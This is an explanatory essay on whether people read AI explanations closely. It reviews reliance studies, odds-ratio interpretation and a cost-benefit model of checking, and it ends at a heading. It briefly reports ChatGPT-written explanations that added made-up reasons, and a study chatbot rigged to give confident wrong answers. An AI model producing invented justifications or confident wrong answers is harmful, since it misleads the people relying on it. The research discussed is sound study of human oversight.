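# Do people need to read AI explanations closely to get useful information from them?

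## What counts as reading an explanation, and as learning something from it

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to the people who use it. Much of the work concerns people who have a decision to make and can accept or overrule an AI system's recommended answer, such as a bank clerk with a loan application, a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis, or a student who has given a chatbot a physics problem. Next to the answer, the system often shows an explanation, which can be text, highlighting, a chart or anything else meant to show why it gave that answer. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that European data protection law also entitles people affected by automated systems to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

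Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, since a person who can see the reasons for an answer should notice when those reasons are bad. Designers have tended to assume that this takes close reading, which means going through the whole explanation and following its content. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, started from that assumption but came to doubt it when they saw their data. Judging whether their doubt is justified requires definitions of "reading" and "learning something".

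### One loan application, six explanations

Suppose a clerk has an application for a 10,000-euro loan. The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, has been in the job for a year, owes 9,000 euros elsewhere and missed two payments last year. The AI's answer is "decline". The examples below show how some common forms of explanation might look on the clerk's screen. The first four are in Ma's survey, and the last two have become familiar through language models.

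| Form | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Missed payments and debt in dark red, time in job in pale red, income in pale green |
| Similar cases | Three past applicants with nearly the same figures, two of whom defaulted |
| Rule | If there are two or more missed payments and less than two years in the job, decline |
| Counterfactual | With no missed payments, the answer would have been "approve" |
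| Written explanation | Two paragraphs about the applicant's debts and payment record |
| Reasoning trace | Several hundred words of intermediate text that the model produced before its answer |

Ma also counts a confidence score ("72% sure") as an explanation, but concedes that it does not directly show how or why the system reached its answer.

The clerk can take in most of the coloured table in a couple of seconds, while the reasoning trace might take her several minutes to read. So a record showing that she spent four seconds on "the explanation" means very little unless we know which one she was looking at.

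### Where the information comes from

The clerk can learn about the AI's answer from the answer itself, surface cues, the gist of the explanation, or the details of the explanation. Only the details require close reading.

People tend to overlook how much they can learn from the AI's answer alone. Suppose the clerk, working alone, gets 65% of applications right, the AI gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. When her own view matches the AI's, the shared view is right about 81% of the time. When they differ, the AI is right only about 56% of the time. This gives her a fairly good idea of when to be careful, without looking at the explanation. In practice, she and the AI will probably get some of the same difficult applications wrong, which makes a match less informative. A match may also discourage her from looking further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work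 in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion led people to scrutinize its reasoning less.

Surface cues are features she can notice without following the content. For example, the explanation might be oddly short, be full of "possibly" and "may", link to a source, or plainly contradict itself. A glance, meaning a look of a few seconds or less, is enough to notice many of these cues, as well as one or two salient items, such as the darkest red cell in the table.

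The gist is the main line of the reasoning, such as "they want to decline because of the missed payments". The clerk can get the gist by skimming, and it can be enough for her to reject an answer. If she knows that the bank has recorded those two payments wrongly, she needs no more detail.

That leaves the detailed content, which she has to check step by step. The explanation might mention three missed payments when the file shows two, or add the same debt twice in a calculation. Neither error would necessarily show in the length, tone or gist.

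Which of these sources a piece of information comes from depends on the form of the explanation. For example, a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences is a surface cue, but finding it takes close reading if the same sentences are 600 words apart in a reasoning trace.

Close reading has limits too. The clerk can follow every step and still not know enough to judge whether a step is true. The explanation also may not describe what the model did. For this reason, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, ask only whether reasoning traces help people check the output, and do not treat the traces as faithful records of a model's computation.

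Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, observe that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's recommendation adds nothing for a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has both. Real clerks don't use all the information in a file, so an explanation can still help them by pointing to something they missed. But on this view much of its value is the effort it saves, and an explanation that takes long study saves less. The argument does not cover explanations that bring in outside facts.

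### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination, as used here, is the share of right answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts. A score of zero means she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Ada and Ben both accept 80% of the right answers, but Ada also accepts 80% of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts only 40%. A third person accepts everything unread, and her score is the always-follow baseline.

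| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Ada | 56 | 24 | 56 + 6 = 62 | 0 |
| Ben | 56 | 12 | 56 + 18 = 74 | 40 points |

Ada would have made more correct decisions by accepting every answer. Ben beats that baseline by only four points because he also rejects 14 right answers. To beat it, a person must reject more wrong answers than right ones, counted in answers rather than percentages. Someone who accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 30 points but makes only 67 correct decisions, which is below the baseline. When the AI is usually right, a person with a modest ability to spot its errors can do worse by acting on that ability than by accepting everything.

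Now suppose that Ada, before she had any explanations, accepted only half of the AI's answers, again without being able to tell right ones from wrong ones, and made 50 correct decisions. An explanation that leads her to accept 80% raises that number to 62, and a more impressive one that leads her to accept 95% raises it to 68. Her accuracy has gone up by 18 points, but she still can't tell which answers are wrong. Confident nonsense could have had the same effect. Her acceptance rate alone is no better a guide to whether she learned anything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that when an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers the person rejects.

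A gain over working alone has the same weakness, though researchers have taken such gains as a sign that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People with the AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the eight experiments.

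Discrimination is a better measure, but it needs a comparison group. If the clerk who gets 65% of applications right ignores the AI completely, her decisions will still match 65% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. Her discrimination is therefore 30 points, all from what she already knew. A study can credit the explanation only if people who see it discriminate better than people who see just the answer.

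Many studies also use a two-step design, in which people decide alone, then see the AI's answer and decide again. This lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of 22 studies. They also found 16 studies that reported the accuracy of final decisions, but warn that accuracy alone does not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

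### Explanations that raise acceptance across the board

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments to avoid the problem of an AI that is more accurate than people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews, 65% on the LSAT), so each could correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or a short written argument.

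On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, they scored 89%, higher than either people or the AI scored alone. With highlighting added, they scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. The other tasks showed the same pattern. People's gains came from the AI's answer and confidence score, which they could read at a glance.

Average accuracy was flat, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes easy to see.

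Lazy reading may explain some of this. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 42% mentioned using the explanation, but only 5% mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said it helped them get through the review faster. But the LSAT explanations were very short, with the arguments for right answers cut to two sentences at most. The researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and just as briefly, which removed most of the surface cues and left readers with content that looked equally good on both sides. Closer reading might have helped, but only people who could find the flaw in the logic.

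Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data and split the participants' shortfall into two parts, one from following the AI too often overall and one from following it on the wrong questions. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped them much.

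*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked a similar question about language models, using hard science and mathematics problems that the participants mostly could not solve. The AI was right half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With a one-sided argument for the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%, so acceptance again rose for both right and wrong answers. The paper calls such explanations, and reasoning traces, persuasive but not informative, but its figures do not quite support that. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 6 points with no explanation, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the full reasoning trace or an argument that gave reasons for and against. But each group had only 25 people with eight problems each, so each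 gap has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The safest conclusion is that acceptance of wrong answers stayed high, at 47% even in the best group.

### Necessary for what?

"People need to read explanations closely" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim that people need to read explanations closely may mean that close reading is necessary for better decisions on average. To test this, researchers can randomly assign people to see a bare answer, a brief explanation or a full one, then compare how accurate their decisions are and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones over many answers. If people who only glance do as well as people who read everything, close reading is not necessary in this sense, at least for that task and that AI.

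Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people need to read closely to catch a particular flaw. If one loan application in a hundred is decided on an illegal consideration, such as the applicant's ethnic origin, a clerk who misses every such case loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. An ordinary experiment would not detect that difference, though the error may be the one that matters most to the bank and the applicant. Planting errors in known places gives more useful evidence. Lim and colleagues put one wrong calculation or false premise into each of 42 reasoning traces and asked people to find the step and name the type of error. Their 50 participants preferred traces organised into plans and subproblems but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step ones. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also measures how often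 a user's comment on the faulty step leads the model to a correct answer. Both studies ask people to look for errors, so they show what readers can find but not what they would normally find. The traces that Lim and colleagues started from also averaged about four steps, far fewer than a long trace from a current model.

Or close reading may be necessary for learning the subject, so that the clerk gets better at judging loans herself. The test is whether she does better on new applications with the AI switched off, because with its help she can make good decisions just by following good advice. Asking her how much she has learned is no substitute for this test. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured learning separately from accuracy and overreliance, and found no correlation between how much people learned and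 either how competent they felt or how mentally demanding they found the task.

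## The University of Bremen study that questioned the need for close reading

Laura Spillner, Rachel Ringe, Robert Porzel and Rainer Malaka, of the University of Bremen, had planned two studies of trust in AI systems that help people make decisions. They wanted to know whether trust depends on the order of the steps in a decision, on whether there is an explanation, and on whether it comes as text or as a picture. When they saw that many participants had spent very little time on the explanations, they shifted their focus to whether people read them. The paper they presented at a workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI 2025, a large AI conference, is an exploratory analysis, which means they looked for patterns in data they already had instead of testing predictions they had made in advance.

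### Fifteen students, and an AI that was right about eleven

The analysis covers 283 people. Each person predicted whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, using a table of facts about each student. They made each prediction twice, once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

There were four conditions. In one, the AI's answer came with no explanation. In the other three, participants saw a feature-importance explanation, which shows how much each item of data counted towards the answer:

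- Highlighting coloured the cells of the student table green or red, with a stronger colour for items that counted more.
- A bar chart showed how far each of the main items moved the student's chance of graduating up or down from the base rate.
- A text described the same items in prose. ChatGPT wrote these texts from the importance values.

Spillner and colleagues describe the content as the same in all three forms, but in the texts ChatGPT also added possible reasons why each item might matter. One text, about 270 words long, explains why a student will probably graduate. It starts with exams passed and tuition fees paid. In the third paragraph, the reader learns that being male slightly lowers this student's chances, supposedly because of "societal and behavioral factors". Someone who read that far would discover that the AI's prediction depends partly on gender, which is the kind of thing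 explanations are meant to reveal. They would also pick up several reasons that ChatGPT had made up and that played no part in the prediction.

### The instruction that 87% of people missed

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the explanations to find out who was taking the study seriously. Anyone who read that explanation all the way through would see the instruction. The researchers planned to exclude the people who missed it from the analysis.

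Of the participants who had the instruction on their screens, 87% failed the test. That was far too many to drop, so the researchers looked for another way to identify careless participants. They checked for a group with implausibly short decision times, but none stood out. They then compared accuracy across decision times, assuming that people who rushed would make worse decisions.

| Time taken for that choice | First choice correct (alone) | Final choice correct (with the AI) |
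|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| All choices | 65.5% | 72.3% |

Each column sorts choices by the time taken for that choice, so a row does not cover the same decisions from start to finish. Spillner and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not differ with the time taken. That fairly describes the first choices, but among the final choices, the slowest were six to eight points less accurate than the others.

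The researchers concluded afterwards that their test was poor and that the instruction was too well hidden. A bigger problem was that the instruction appeared in the easiest of the 15 tasks, where every participant had already picked the right answer and the AI agreed with them. Nobody had much reason to read on, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how people read when the AI contradicts them. Some participants may also have seen the instruction and ignored it because they thought it was a glitch.

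Still, the failed test is useful evidence that people can miss details in an explanation. Most people missed a line that didn't belong there and still answered correctly about the student. There is no obvious reason they would have noticed a sentence about the student's gender instead. This is worrying for a bank or university that relies on its staff to spot improper considerations.

### How long people looked

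In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The timer ran until they made their second choice, so that time also included reading the AI's answer, any second look at the student table, and clicking.

Other researchers have been wary of such timings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did not treat time on a page as a measure of mental effort, because the timer kept running while people entered ratings and people could switch to another browser tab. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) likewise did not treat the time an explanation was on screen as a direct measure of active reading. These problems make it hard to show that somebody read an explanation, but they matter less for showing that somebody didn't, since a person who moved on after four seconds cannot have read for longer than that.

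Spillner and colleagues used a regression model to estimate how several factors affected the time participants took to make their second choice. Participants typically took about 4 seconds when the AI disagreed with their first choice and gave no explanation. Highlighting multiplied that time by 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.0. When the AI agreed, participants took 54% as long as when it disagreed. The researchers suspect that people look harder when the AI's answer surprises them.

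Multiplying these figures gives about 16 seconds for a text when the AI disagreed and about 9 seconds when it agreed. A typical adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so 270 words would take more than a minute. If the other texts were about as long as that one, the typical participant had time to read at most a quarter of the text, even when the AI disagreed with them, and so was skimming at best. The researchers caution that the forms differ in length and complexity, so the longer times for text and charts don't necessarily mean that people thought harder about them.

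They also found that people who were slow over their first choice tended to be slow over the second. They report 26% more time on the second choice for every doubling of time on the first, which may be too high. The coefficient in their model is 0.234, and raising e (about 2.72) to that power gives the 26% increase. Rodríguez-Barranco, Tobías and colleagues (2017), in *Standardizing effect size from linear regression models with log-transformed variables for meta-analysis*, explain that one unit on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the original quantity by the base of the logarithm. If the model uses natural logarithms, the 26% increase applies when the first choice takes 2.72 times as long. A doubling would add about 18%, because 2 to the power 0.234 is about 1.18.

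If Spillner and colleagues used base-2 logarithms for the first decision time, their wording is correct. But they evidently used natural logarithms for the second, because only those give their baseline of 4 seconds, and mixing the two would be odd. The finding holds either way, though it is somewhat weaker.

### When people switched to the AI's answer

Because there were only two options, whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them had to be right. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 42.9% of disagreements. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

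Spillner and colleagues call switching to a wrong answer "overtrust" and refusing to switch to a right one "undertrust". These terms are narrower than overreliance and underreliance because they exclude cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Participants turned down the AI's correct answer about half the time and gave up their own correct answer about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this is not ideal.

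The 14-point gap between 48% and 34% means that people were better than chance at knowing when to switch, but the explanations may have contributed nothing to it. When the AI was wrong in a disagreement, the participant had been right. People who are right often have better grounds for their choice and hold on to it more firmly, which alone could produce a gap.

Prior experience with AI made a considerable difference.

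| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

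People without AI experience who got a text explanation followed the AI about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether it was right. The explanations persuaded them but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern on two of their three tasks. People with AI experience who saw a bar chart did even worse, switching to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

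Among people with AI experience, those who saw highlighting or no explanation seem to have been better at telling the AI's good advice from bad than those who saw the texts, although Spillner and colleagues think the texts worked best for experienced people. Experienced participants switched to wrong answers 32.3% of the time overall. The text group (36.9%) and the chart group (59.0%) were both above that average, so the highlighting and no-explanation groups together must have been below it. If the four groups were about the same size, those two together switched to roughly 17% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones, a gap of about 25 points. They missed more of the AI's good advice than the text group did.

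I would not draw strong conclusions from this breakdown, which the researchers present as descriptive and did not include in their statistical model.

 The subgroups may also be small.

The paper makes the effect of the explanations on switching look larger than it was. Spillner and colleagues write that participants were 4.9 times as likely to switch with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as likely with a text, but those numbers are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. When an event is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than the ratio of chances. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients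 on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

The model's baseline odds of switching are 0.574, which convert to a chance of about 36%. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 for text gives a chance of about 79%, and multiplying them by 4.9 for the chart gives about 74%. So people were a little over twice as likely to switch with either the text or the chart.

Even that applies only to people without AI experience, because the model has a separate term for experienced people who saw a text. For them, a text made switching about one and a half times as likely, raising the chance from about 31% to 46%. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the text odds ratio runs from 2.0 to 21.7.

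The researchers also report that people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it, and suggest that these people had become attached to it. They report an 18% drop for each doubling of the time, but if they used natural logarithms, each doubling would lower the odds by about 13%.

### Did people get anything from a glance?

Spillner and colleagues infer that participants who only glanced "must have gotten helpful information from the AI suggestions and the explanations". Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, a statistically significant increase. But participants saw the AI's answer and the explanation together, so the gain over working alone could have come from either.

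The AI's answer alone was enough to produce the whole gain. Someone who always followed it would have been right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73.3%, which is one percentage point above the participants' average. Even the fastest final choices, at 75.1% correct, were less than two points above that baseline.

Quick decisions were at least as accurate as slow ones, but this may reflect which decisions were quick rather than show that glancing is enough. Suppose, as with the loan clerk, that participants and the AI made their mistakes independently. When they agreed, they would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, and participants switched at the rates Spillner and colleagues report, the final choice would be right only about 55% of the time. The assumption is a simplification, but it implies an overall accuracy of about 72% and switching in about 42% of disagreements, both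 very close to the real figures.

Agreement also cut decision times nearly in half, so the quick decisions must have included more agreements. If 70% of the fastest decisions and 40% of the slowest were agreements, the fastest would be about 75% accurate and the slowest about 67%. Those are almost exactly the accuracies in the table, and they could arise without anyone learning anything from an explanation. The 70% and 40% are made up to fit the table, but they are plausible.

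On the same assumption, participants' choices before seeing the AI's answer would match 65.5% of the AI's right answers and 34.5% of its wrong ones. The 31-point difference is an estimate of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their final choices, made after seeing the AI's answer, would match about 82% and 57%, a difference of 25 points. Participants became more accurate because they accepted more answers from an AI that was right more often than they were. They did not get better at spotting its mistakes, and may have become slightly worse at it.

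Difficulty causes a similar problem, since people decide quickly when a case is easy. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) asked 25 people to choose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. The selfish choices were faster, at 2.8 seconds against 3.1, because the experiment contained more cases in which the selfish option was clearly more attractive. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option, the difference in speed disappeared. The faster selfish choices were therefore not evidence that selfishness is intuitive, although some psychologists would interpret them that way.

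A participant who spent 25 seconds on a student may likewise have been stuck on a hard case. The slowest final choices were 66.8% correct, but they might have been much less accurate after only a glance, in which case close reading helped a good deal. Only random assignment could settle this, and Spillner and colleagues let people take as long as they liked. The pattern also isn't universal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who took longer were slightly more accurate, with a weak correlation of 0.325.

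The condition without explanations offers a better test. If glancing at explanations were useful, people in the other three conditions should have been better at knowing when to switch than people who saw none. Spillner and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that no type of explanation appeared to have been very helpful. Even this comparison is shaky, because they collected the data in two rounds with differently built AIs. A difference between two conditions, or the lack of one, could reflect the AI rather than the explanations.

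The study gives good evidence that many people do not read explanations through, and that those who answered quickly were not clicking at random, since their first choices were as accurate as anyone else's. It also shows that people can reach a respectable average while missing a planted detail. It is a reasonable guess that the quick participants got useful information by glancing at the explanations, but the data would look much the same if they had ignored the explanations and taken account of the AI's answer.

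Spillner and colleagues say they could not tell whether people's final decisions depend on the mere presence of an explanation, its general format, a few important items in it, or its full content. They say that they themselves often notice that a language model has given a source but pay little attention to what the source contains. Settling the question would require measuring what people look at, and the researchers worry that participants will read more carefully than usual if they know about the measurement or expect questions on the explanation afterwards.

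## Why people read some explanations and skip others

The Bremen participants spent about half as long on the AI's answer when it agreed with them. That makes sense if people read an explanation only when they expect it to be worth the effort, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues. In this account, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets the AI's mistakes through, while checking takes time and attention. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously.

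Vasconcelos and colleagues think that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because the explanations didn't save people any effort. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were easy to judge unaided, while the arguments for the LSAT answers were too complicated to help much. If the loan clerk needs as long to check the AI's reasoning as to assess the application herself, the explanation doesn't save her any time.

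### When reading pays

The account comes down to a simple rule, although Vasconcelos and colleagues do not write it as a formula. Reading pays when

p × G > c

p is the chance that reading turns a wrong decision into a right one, minus the chance that it does the reverse. G is what the reader gains from being right instead of wrong, and c is the time and effort reading takes.

Suppose reading the explanation takes the clerk two minutes and her time is worth 30 euros an hour, so c is 1 euro. Being right is worth 10 euros to her. She goes with the AI's answer if she doesn't read the explanation. When she reads it, she catches 40% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. As in the earlier example, she is right 65% of the time on her own, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

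| | The AI agrees with her | The AI disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI's answer is wrong | 18.8% | 44.3% |
| Chance that reading corrects the decision (p) | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Expected gain from reading (p × G) | €0.75 | €1.77 |
| Cost of reading (c) | €1.00 | €1.00 |

She should read the explanation when the AI disagrees with her and skip it when the AI agrees. Reading the explanations for 100 agreements would take 100 euros' worth of her time and gain her 75 euros. Skipping them lets some mistakes through, but those mistakes would cost her less than the time needed to find them.

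The bank may value reading the explanations more than the clerk does. If a wrong decision costs the bank 500 euros, reading is worth 37.50 euros to it even when the clerk and the AI agree. So it can be sensible for the clerk to skip explanations that her employer would like her to read.

The value of p can also be negative. If an explanation is more likely to make her abandon a right decision than a wrong one, she is better off ignoring it even if reading it takes no effort.

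The clerk can't know p before she reads, so she has to guess it from something easier to judge, such as whether the answer looks odd. Language model users describe doing much the same. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they were less able to check it from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Another only verified answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". Looking thorough can make an answer less likely to be verified. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not verify an answer because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". But people's accounts of their own habits are weak evidence, and experiments that vary the effort of checking or the stakes of a mistake are a better way to learn what people do.

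### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked online participants which of four exits a maze led to and showed them a simulated AI's suggestion. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

There were 731 participants in all. Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier participants, so the five studies are not independent tests.

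| Study | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Maze size; answer alone or with a highlighted path | In hard mazes, the odds of overreliance were 5.7 times as high without the path. There was no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. |
| 2 (340 people, 170 new) | Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right...") | The odds were about 5 times as high with words, in both medium and hard mazes. |
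| 3 (286 people, 31 new) | How obvious the highlighting made the mistake | Overreliance fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. |
| 4 (114 people) | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer in hard mazes | The odds were 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus. |
| 5 (76 people) | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighting than for words. |

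The odds are converted from the paper's model estimates, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale because one interval runs from 5 to 154, and a difference in percentage points can't exceed 100. On hard mazes, a person who would accept 50% of the AI's wrong answers without an explanation would accept about 15% with the highlighted path (95% interval: about 6% to 29%).

The written directions contained the same path as the highlighting, so a reader who traced them closely through the maze could have found the wall. But people did not get this information from the directions, and their overreliance was no different than with no explanation.

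That doesn't prove they chose not to look, though, because some may have tried to follow the path through a maze of 50 by 50 squares and missed the wall. Study 4 is better evidence of choice. The mazes were equally hard at both rates of pay, but people accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake.

In Study 5, participants chose between solving a maze with just the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice to approach the amount at which participants valued the two options equally. People gave up 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. These preferences fit the account's predictions, although 19 credits were worth only about two cents.

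I put little weight on the 0% in Study 3. Only 15 people saw the blue path, with about three wrong answers each. The colour change also showed exactly where the mistake was, and a real system that could detect the illegal step would presumably not have recommended that exit.

Before turning to mazes, the researchers preregistered two studies using questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph as the easy version and five as the hard one. They stopped these studies early because the effects looked small. At least 7 of 17 participants in the hard version of one study, and 17 of 57 in the other, said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text when they had only the AI's answer. The researchers concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to search. They also suggest that the medium mazes, where highlighting had no clear effect, were not hard enough.

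Both accounts are plausible, but they point to a weakness in the theory. If researchers decide that a task was too easy only after an explanation has failed to help, they can fit almost any result to the theory. The theory would be more convincing if they measured beforehand how much effort it takes to do the task and to check the explanation, then predicted where explanations would help.

### Is it really a choice?

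The rival view is that overreliance comes from cognitive bias or misplaced trust. People may anchor on the AI's answer because they see it first, or assume the AI is competent simply because it offers an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves cite a study in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

The maze experiment offers some evidence against this view. If every explanation inspired trust, the written directions should have increased overreliance, but they didn't. However, the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Trust may matter more with a fluent chatbot from a famous company. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the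 AI were more likely to follow its advice, and reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer instead of reasoning for oneself. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants in their research solved problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

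In their third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. So people respond to incentives, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but participants still accepted most of the bad advice. It is unclear how much of the change came from the money, because the feedback would have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes.

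A second experiment from 2026 is harder to explain as sensible choice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the researchers used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Paying people with the AI for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people without it scored.

They may not have known that. Someone who thinks the AI is nearly always right will estimate p as close to zero and see no point in checking. Misplaced trust then fits within the cost-benefit rule, because it leads people to underestimate p. The two views conflict only when people accept an answer they know is doubtful, despite having good reason to care whether it is right. Neither experiment isolates that case.

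### When the reader and the AI make the same mistake

A reader who follows the rule of reading more closely when the AI disagrees with her can still miss a mistake they both make, because their agreement gives her no reason to look again.

How often this happens depends on whether the clerk's and the AI's mistakes are correlated. In the table below, the clerk still gets 65 of 100 applications right and the AI gets 70 right. In the correlated case, 20 of the AI's 30 mistakes are on applications she also gets wrong, which is a correlation of about 0.43.

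| Out of 100 applications | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45.5 | 55 |
| Only the AI wrong | 19.5 | 10 |
| Only the clerk wrong | 24.5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10.5 | 20 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 19% | 27% |

By comparing the AI's answers with her own view, the clerk can spot about two-thirds of its errors if their mistakes are independent, but only one-third if those mistakes are correlated. In the correlated case, she also sees the AI agree with her on 75 applications instead of 56. That will probably make her trust it more, although each agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right.

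By the rule, she should now read the explanation even when she and the AI agree. If she still catches 40% of wrong answers, reading is worth 1.07 euros and costs 1 euro. But 40% is probably too optimistic for mistakes that she shares. If she and the AI both believe that a short time in a job is a sure sign of default, an explanation that says so will look right to her however closely she reads it. If her catch rate falls below 37.5%, reading is again worth less than it costs.

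The mazes hardly test this problem. If a person and the AI made mistakes independently, they would choose the same wrong exit in only about 1% of the four-exit mazes, and few people would mistakenly trace a path through a wall. The risk seems greater with language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up common misconceptions.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give an example in which they treat shared mistakes as negligible. A question has 1,000 possible answers, and the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%. They put the chance of both choosing the same wrong answer at less than one in a million, but that is the chance for one particular wrong answer. Over all 999 wrong answers, the chance is about one in 5,500. This is still very small, but it assumes that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers, when real mistakes tend to cluster on the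 tempting ones.

### What an explanation lets people check

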